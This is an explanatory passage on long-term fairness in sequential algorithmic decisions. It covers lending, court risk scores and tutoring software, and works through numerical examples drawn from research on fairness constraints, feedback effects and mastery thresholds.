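The last column assumes that repaying would raise any applicant's later chance to 85%. The 80% cutoff is right for one round but too strict for three. The bank should still approve if a default on the second loan also ended the relationship, because the total for three loans would be about +0.097. A less patient bank, with γ below about 0.76, should refuse even with three loans, because the later profits then count for too little.

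### Four kinds of long-term fairness

The bank in this example lends more freely because it expects to profit, but that does not make its policy fair. **Long-term fairness** is fairness judged over many rounds of decisions, taking into account how those decisions affect the people subject to them. Researchers have turned this idea into several requirements.

Fairness at every step means applying an ordinary fairness rule in each round. Under equal opportunity, for example, applicants who would repay the lender must have the same approval rate in both groups every year.

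Equal cumulative benefit compares what each group receives over the whole sequence. Let b be 1 in a round when a person gets a loan and 0 otherwise. The lender has to make the average of

b₀ + γb₁ + γ²b₂ + …

the same in both groups, so extra loans in one year can make up for a shortage in another.

Equal qualification in the long run means that the share of people who would repay ends up the same in each group. It does not limit how the lender treats anyone along the way.

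The rule against favoring a worse candidate while learning protects individuals. A lender that is still finding out who repays may give Ana a better chance of a loan than Ben only if she is actually more likely to repay.

A policy can meet one of these demands and fail others. Suppose 80 of 100 people in group A would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in group B. Each year, a lender approves 90% of the people in each group who would repay and nobody else. This policy always satisfies equal opportunity, but group A gets 72 loans a year and group B gets 45. If the share who would repay stays the same in each group, the groups will also never become equally qualified.

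Gohar and colleagues also describe measures based on effort. One compares how likely refused people in each group are to qualify after a limited improvement. Suppose the cutoff score is 650 and a refused applicant can realistically gain 20 points in a year. If 40% of the refused people in one group score at least 630, but only 15% in the other, people in the second group will find it much harder to recover from a refusal.

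### Equal rates every year, unequal rates overall

Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues extended Liu and colleagues' one-step lending model to simulate a bank that lends over many rounds and enforces equal opportunity in each. The bank chooses its cutoffs using the results of earlier loans. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan 2020) describes the simulation and the software Google released for building others like it.

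In each round, the bank approved the same share of each group's applicants who would have repaid, but over the whole simulation the shares differed. An invented example shows how this can happen.

| Would-be repayers who get a loan | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Year 1 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Year 2 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Both years | 200 of 300 (67%) | 80 of 150 (53%) |

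The bank was more generous in the second year, when group A had more applicants who would repay and group B had fewer. Statisticians call this kind of reversal or mismatch Simpson's paradox.

The overall gap is weak evidence of unfair treatment, because would-be repayers who applied in the same year had the same chance of approval in both groups. The fall in group B's would-be repayers from 100 to 50 is more worrying. If the bank's lending caused it, the bank harmed the group while meeting its fairness rule every year, and neither the yearly nor the overall approval rates would show the cause.

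### Equal benefit over many loans

In *Fairness with Dynamics*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) looked for policies that maximize a bank's reward while keeping the groups' cumulative benefits nearly equal. In their model, the state consists of two numbers that represent the bank's evidence that a borrower will repay or default. A borrower with 8 for repayment and 2 for default has an estimated repayment chance of 8/10, or 80%. Repaying a loan adds 1 to the first number and raises the estimate to 82%, while defaulting adds 1 to the second and lowers it to 73%.

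A refusal can also do harm in this model, since the applicant may turn to more expensive loans and become less able to repay. If a refusal adds 0.5 to the signs of default, the applicant's chance of repaying falls to 76%.

Wen and colleagues took the starting scores from the 2003 credit data and compared white borrowers with a single group of Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They allowed a gap of up to 0.10 in how often the two groups got loans, with earlier rounds counting for more.

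| Policy | Gap between groups | Bank's reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Race-blind, with no fairness rule | 0.42 | 10.43 |
| Demographic parity, ignoring how decisions change people | 0.14 | 10.41 |
| Demographic parity over the whole sequence | 0.10 | 10.40 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 0 | 10.00 |

The policy that planned for the whole sequence met the limit and reduced the bank's reward by only 0.3%. But the simpler policy had already closed most of the gap. For equal opportunity, the difference between the two policies was smaller still, with a gap of 0.11 for the simpler one and 0.10 for the one that planned ahead. The experiment is therefore modest evidence for planning ahead, and better evidence that a bank can satisfy a fairness rule with little loss of reward.

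Wen and colleagues also proved that in some Markov decision processes no policy benefits both groups equally. A school might face this problem if the benefit is graduation and one group starts so far behind that none of the available help lets it catch up. In lending, if the benefit is receiving a loan, a policy that benefits both groups equally always exists, because the bank can ignore the scores and give everyone the same chance of a loan. The last row of the table shows the resulting loss.

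Wen and colleagues treat every loan as a benefit, which is a weakness because a default can leave the borrower worse off. They also chose some important numbers by hand, including the harm from a refusal, and say that estimating them would take data that follow borrowers over time.

### Does approval help people qualify?

In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020), Zhang, Tu and colleagues asked whether fairness at every step eventually makes groups equally qualified. They assumed that the institution maximizes its immediate gain in each round.

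Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, s the share of qualified people who stay qualified, and g the share of unqualified people who become qualified. The next round's share is

next q = s × q + g × (1 − q).

If s and g stay constant, q settles at g/(1 − s + g). Both s and g depend on whom the institution approves and how people respond.

Approval might give people resources or confidence, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. Approval might also make people less motivated to stay qualified. In the invented example below, a strict rule approves 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, and a lenient rule approves 90% and 40% of them, respectively.

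| | Approval gives a leg-up | Approval reduces motivation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qualified people who stay qualified, if approved | 90% | 70% |
| Qualified people who stay qualified, if refused | 70% | 90% |
| Unqualified people who become qualified, if approved | 40% | 10% |
| Unqualified people who become qualified, if refused | 10% | 40% |
| Long-run qualified share under the strict rule | 53% | 57% |
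| Long-run qualified share under the lenient rule | 65% | 50% |

Relaxing the rule raises the qualified share by 12 points in one case and lowers it by 7 in the other.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the same fairness rules can narrow or widen the long-run gap in qualification between two groups, depending on how acceptance affects people. They considered cases where equally qualified people in both groups get similar scores, but one group finds it harder to become or stay qualified. If acceptance mainly helps people become or stay qualified (the leg-up effect), demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the gap or leave it unchanged. If acceptance mainly reduces motivation, these rules can widen the gap but never narrow it. The disadvantaged group never overtakes the other in either case. The proofs assume that the groups' qualification rates have only one equilibrium.

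Zhang and colleagues considered a biased test that gives unqualified people in one group lower scores than unqualified people in the other, although both groups respond to decisions in the same way. If approval makes people more likely to be qualified later, and the institution gains enough from approving a qualified applicant, equal opportunity always narrows the long-run gap between the groups. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or reverse it.

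Even if two groups would become equally qualified under an unconstrained policy, adding either fairness rule prevents this when equally qualified people in the two groups tend to get different scores.

Direct help is more predictable. In the model, anything that makes people more likely to become or stay qualified raises their group's long-run share of qualified people. In the leg-up example, suppose the institution keeps its strict rule but trains the people it refuses, so that 20% of the unqualified ones become qualified instead of 10%. The long-run share then rises from 53% to 63%, nearly as much as under the lenient rule. When the groups' prospects differ too much, no choice of cutoffs can make them equally qualified.

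### Credit scores and COMPAS over many rounds

Zhang and colleagues then ran simulations that started from real data. With the 2003 credit scores and an assumed leg-up effect, demographic parity generally brought Black and white repayment rates closer together than equal opportunity did, and equal opportunity sometimes widened the gap. In the calculations by Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, equal opportunity looked like the better compromise because it cost the lender much less. When Zhang and colleagues assumed that Black borrowers had a lower chance of becoming or staying able to repay after each decision, inequality grew.

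In the simulations based on COMPAS data, a high predicted risk of reoffending leads to jail. The simulations used 125 sets of numbers for how jail affects people. When jail made people less likely to reoffend, jailing more people always lowered the long-run rate of reoffending in the simulations that reached a steady state. When jail made people more likely to reoffend, jailing fewer people lowered the rate in 99% of cases.

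In 29% of the simulations where jail reduced reoffending, the reoffending rate kept swinging up and down. A high rate can lead the court to jail many people, which lowers the rate. The court then jails fewer people, and the rate rises again. Evaluators who looked at only one or two rounds could mistake part of this swing for lasting success or failure.

The simulation does not show which case applies to a real court. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found no clear net effect of detention on future crime. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such effects can be extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can sometimes reverse the conclusion.

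### Escaping the conflict between fairness measures

The impossibility results in the COMPAS dispute treat each group's base rate as fixed. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) ask whether an institution could remove the conflict between fairness criteria by changing the base rates. If two groups eventually have the same share of qualified people, one policy may be able to give them equal approval rates, equal error rates and equally reliable decisions.

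Somerstep and colleagues' main example is an employer whose hiring rules influence which skills workers learn. In the simplest version, the employer has one interview score and chooses a cutoff for each group. One group either starts with fewer skills or finds training more expensive. To make the groups equally productive, the employer has to give the disadvantaged group a stronger incentive to train, which requires a different cutoff. But equal error rates require the same cutoff for both groups, and the paper proves that no policy of this kind can achieve both equal productivity and equal error rates.

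The employer has more options if it measures many skills, some of which workers can improve. It can give more weight to a trainable skill, such as programming, for workers in the disadvantaged group, so that more of them learn it. It can then equalize the groups' error rates by adjusting the weights on skills that workers can't improve, which doesn't affect anyone's incentive to train. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, with enough skills of both kinds, many policies make the groups equally productive and satisfy all the fairness measures at once.

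In simulations, their method came close to satisfying all of them, although small gaps remained among workers who weren't in the algorithm's training data. The method requires the employer to know how workers respond to its rules, including what it costs them to get training. It also aims only for fairness in the long run and doesn't control what happens before then.

Somerstep and colleagues say their result can achieve reform without unequal treatment, by which they mean equal long-run approval and error rates across groups. But the employer weighs the same skill differently depending on a worker's group, which is disparate treatment. A lender that did this by race would break American law.

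The approach also suits education and lending better than recidivism prediction. A pupil can learn algebra and a borrower can pay off debts, but a defendant can't change their age or past convictions, which are among the strongest predictors of rearrest. A court that wanted to equalize base rates would probably need measures separate from the score, such as help that makes new arrests less likely.

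### Learning without favoring a worse candidate

An institution that doesn't know people's outcomes in advance has to learn while it makes decisions. The computer scientist Matthew Joseph and colleagues proposed a fairness rule for this situation. With high probability, the learner must never choose one option more often than another unless the favored option really is better on average. *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, a survey by Zhang and Liu (2020), explains the rule.

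Suppose a lender offers one test loan a month to one of four kinds of applicant. It has used the results so far to estimate a range for each kind's repayment rate.

| Kind of applicant | Likely repayment rate |
|---|---:|
| A | 70–90% |
| B | 60–75% |
| C | 50–65% |
| D | 20–40% |

The ranges for A and B overlap, so the lender can't yet be sure which is better. The same is true of B and C. The algorithm links these overlapping ranges into a chain and gives A, B and C the same chance of the next loan, excluding only D. It does this even though A is clearly better than C, because giving A a better chance than C would mean favoring either A over B or B over C without good evidence.

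Zhang and Liu report that in some cases this caution causes any learner that follows the rule to keep making substantial losses for a number of rounds that grows with the cube of the number of options, so doubling the options can mean eight times as many rounds. One poorly understood group can also prolong the lottery for everyone. If the lender adds a kind E with a range of 30–95%, that range overlaps all the others, and even D goes back into the lottery.

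The rule conflicts with a common method of learning, which is to try the option that might turn out best. That method would choose E because of its 95% upper limit, although A may be better. Lee and colleagues' proposal to give people better odds when predictions about them are uncertain raises the same conflict. They distinguish it from affirmative action because the extra chance depends on uncertainty, not group membership. An applicant from a well-documented group may still object to losing a loan to a riskier applicant about whom less is known.

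Shahin Jabbari and colleagues (2017) studied a related rule for Markov decision processes. Wen and colleagues point out that the policy that earns the most is always fair under this rule. The rule protects people from a lender's ignorance, but it requires nothing more of a lender that knows how people respond. Such a lender could keep satisfying the rule while the gap between two groups grew.

### What newer methods need to know

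Lenders and courts rarely know the transitions (how people's circumstances change after a decision) in advance, and they have to wait a long time to observe them. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) notes that recidivism datasets typically cover two years, that students usually graduate three to six years after admission, and that some loans last 30 years. A court that waited two years for results before each change to its policy would need 40 years to make 20 changes.

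Rateike and colleagues therefore estimate the transitions from past records and look for one policy that leads to a chosen fair state, such as equal credit scores, from any starting point. The lender can check where the policy should lead before using it on anyone, and applicants with the same features face the same odds every year. Subsidies can keep results fair in the meantime. The method's weak point is its assumption that people will keep responding in the same way, which might not hold in a financial crisis.

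Cano Córdoba (2025) takes a different approach in *Towards Responsible AI*, using "fairness shields" that override some of an algorithm's decisions to guarantee a group fairness rule at the end of a fixed period. Suppose a lender has to keep two groups' approval rates within 10 percentage points after 10 applicants from each. It has approved 6 of 9 people in group A and 4 of 9 in group B. It must now refuse the last person in A and approve the last person in B, whatever their scores. A shield that plans ahead can limit the harm from overrides by intervening earlier, but individual applicants still bear the consequences of mistakes made with others. Meeting the rule in one period also doesn't guarantee that it will hold over later ones.

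*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) describes a framework that finds several policies, each with a different balance of performance and fairness, so that the people responsible can choose among them. In simulated hiring and fraud detection, fairness between groups did not guarantee fairness between individuals, or vice versa.

Two papers focus on how decisions affect people rather than on approval rates. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) proves that simple policies that prioritize raising scores can keep the gap between groups' average scores below a set limit without losing much reward. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) compares policies that aim for equal wealth with policies that approve creditworthy people at equal rates. These aims can conflict. A bank may approve every creditworthy applicant in both groups while one group stays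 poorer because fewer of its members are creditworthy.

| Method | Aim | What someone has to know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Rateike and colleagues | A fixed policy that leads to a fair state | How people respond to decisions, and that this will not change |
| Cano Córdoba | Group fairness by the end of a set period | Who is likely to apply next, and the cost of each override |
| *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* | A choice of policies | Which fairness measures matter, and how much |
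| *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* | A limited gap in average scores | Which decisions raise people's scores |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Fairness despite missing outcomes | That accepted people can stand in for similar people who were refused |

Past records of how people responded are the most valuable of these ingredients and the hardest to get. Lenders have long repayment histories, but only for applicants they accepted. Schools are better placed to collect such records, because software can record a pupil's responses to hundreds of decisions in a single year.

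### Software that decides when a pupil has learned a skill

Tutoring software makes such decisions after every exercise, when it can give the pupil more practice or move on to the next skill. The state is the software's estimate of whether the pupil has learned the current skill.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, studied a widely used method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, and that a pupil who doesn't has some chance of learning it from each exercise. Pupils who know the skill sometimes slip, and those who don't sometimes guess correctly. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the probability that the pupil knows the skill, and it typically moves on once that probability reaches 95%.

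Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning the skill from each exercise, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance. They fitted one model to a mixture of both, which gave a learning chance of 9.6%. If a pupil answers the first four exercises correctly, this model estimates a probability of about 97% that the pupil knows the skill, so the software moves on. The correct model for slow learners would give only 84%. The software is too likely to treat a slow learner's lucky guesses as knowledge because its model assumes a higher learning rate.

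The table shows how often the software moved on before a pupil had learned the skill, and how many unnecessary exercises it gave to pupils who had already learned it.

| Method | Slow learners who missed the skill | Fast learners who missed it | Extra exercises, slow / fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 / 5.1 |
| Correct model for each type | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 / 3.3 |
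| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 / 9.8 |

The differences could add up over a course. If a course has 20 skills and the software's mistakes are independent, about 94% of fast learners would learn all 20, but only 32% of slow learners would. The gap could be wider if later skills depend on earlier ones.

Even so, the software was much fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice. A school that gave all pupils the same number of exercises would have to assign about 46 unnecessary ones on average to make the gap between slow and fast learners as small as the mixed model did.

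Separate models fix the problem only if the software's assumptions about how pupils learn are correct. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated pupils who improve gradually instead of learning a skill all at once. When the usual software classified these pupils as having mastered the skill, slow learners answered the next question correctly 49% of the time and fast learners 60%. Fitting a separate model to each group left the gap at 11 points. A model that assumed gradual learning and estimated each pupil's progress as they practised raised both groups to about 96%. It also worked for pupils who learned all at once, but gave the slow ones about 19 unnecessary exercises each.

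These results depend on Doroudi and Brunskill's explicit judgment that an outcome is fair if slow and fast learners reach the same level, even if slow learners take longer. A pupil who spends an extra hour on fractions every week might disagree, especially if that hour replaces another activity.

Evidence from real pupils supports this. When Corbett and Anderson introduced knowledge tracing in 1994, they found that below-average students got less practice than they needed and did worse on the test than the model predicted. Lower-performing students still tended to score lower after the researchers adjusted the model for individuals. Khan Academy, an online learning site, later looked at students who had just answered 10 questions correctly in a row and found that those who had taken longer to get there were more likely to get the next one wrong.

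More recently, researchers have tried to estimate each pupil's learning rate during tutoring. They have also found that a model can look fair when judged by its predictions and still lead to unfair decisions about practice. However, the evidence that the newer methods close the gap comes mainly from simulations, and Doroudi and Brunskill call for tests with actual learners.

### Which lessons still hold

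The earlier cases in lending, courts and schools mostly concerned single decisions. Some of their lessons change when a policy acts repeatedly.

| Lesson from single decisions | In a sequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The error that matters most depends on what the decision does to people | Holds in altered form | The cost of an error includes its effects on later rounds |
| A single cutoff treats people with equal risk alike | Holds in altered form | People with equal risk today can have different prospects |
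| A score can pass every test and still predict the wrong thing | Holds | A policy that pursues a poor label can make the record look better without helping anyone |
| Outcomes are missing for people the institution refused | Holds | The institution also has to learn what the refusal did to them |
| A score's effect depends on the people who use it | Holds | Their choices change who comes back and in what state |
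| A rule that is fair today is fair overall | Fails | Decisions can change the groups, and equal yearly rates may not add up |

Over one round of the three-loan example, a default costs the bank four times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. Over three rounds, that refusal also loses the bank two later loans worth 0.25 each, so its cost rises from 1 to 1.5 and the ratio falls to about 2.7. A fairness audit that uses the one-round costs will understate the cost of wrongful refusals.

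A single cutoff on today's risk is harder to defend when approving a loan can change an applicant's future risk. Suppose two applicants both have a 75% chance of repaying. Repaying would raise one applicant's chance to 85% but leave the other's unchanged. With three rounds of lending ahead, the bank gains by approving the first and loses by approving the second. It could still apply one rule to everyone by ranking applicants by their long-run value. In the model of Wen and colleagues, the most profitable policy ignores race because the state already contains everything the bank needs to know, but real credit files are much less complete.

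Missing outcomes become a bigger problem when refused people stop applying. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues built a simulation of this in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, in which applicants give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. Suppose 100 people in a group would repay and the bank approves 40 of them. If 40 of the other 60 stop applying and the bank approves the same 40 people next year, its approval rate for applicants who would repay rises from 40% to 67% (40 out of 60) without any extra loans.

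A school that judged its tutoring software by the number of skills labelled as mastered could improve the figure by lowering the 95% threshold for mastery, but pupils would then move on sooner and know less.

Almost all the evidence about repeated decisions in lending and courts comes from simulations. Some start from real credit scores or COMPAS records, but the researchers supply the numbers for how people respond. These simulations can show that a rule can backfire, but not how likely that is at a particular bank or court. The evidence from education is somewhat stronger because researchers have seen slower learners fall short in real classrooms and on a real website.

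The simulations of courts also leave out the judge. A policy that would make two groups equally likely to reoffend after ten years if judges always followed it might have quite different results where judges often overrule recommendations, as they did in Kentucky.
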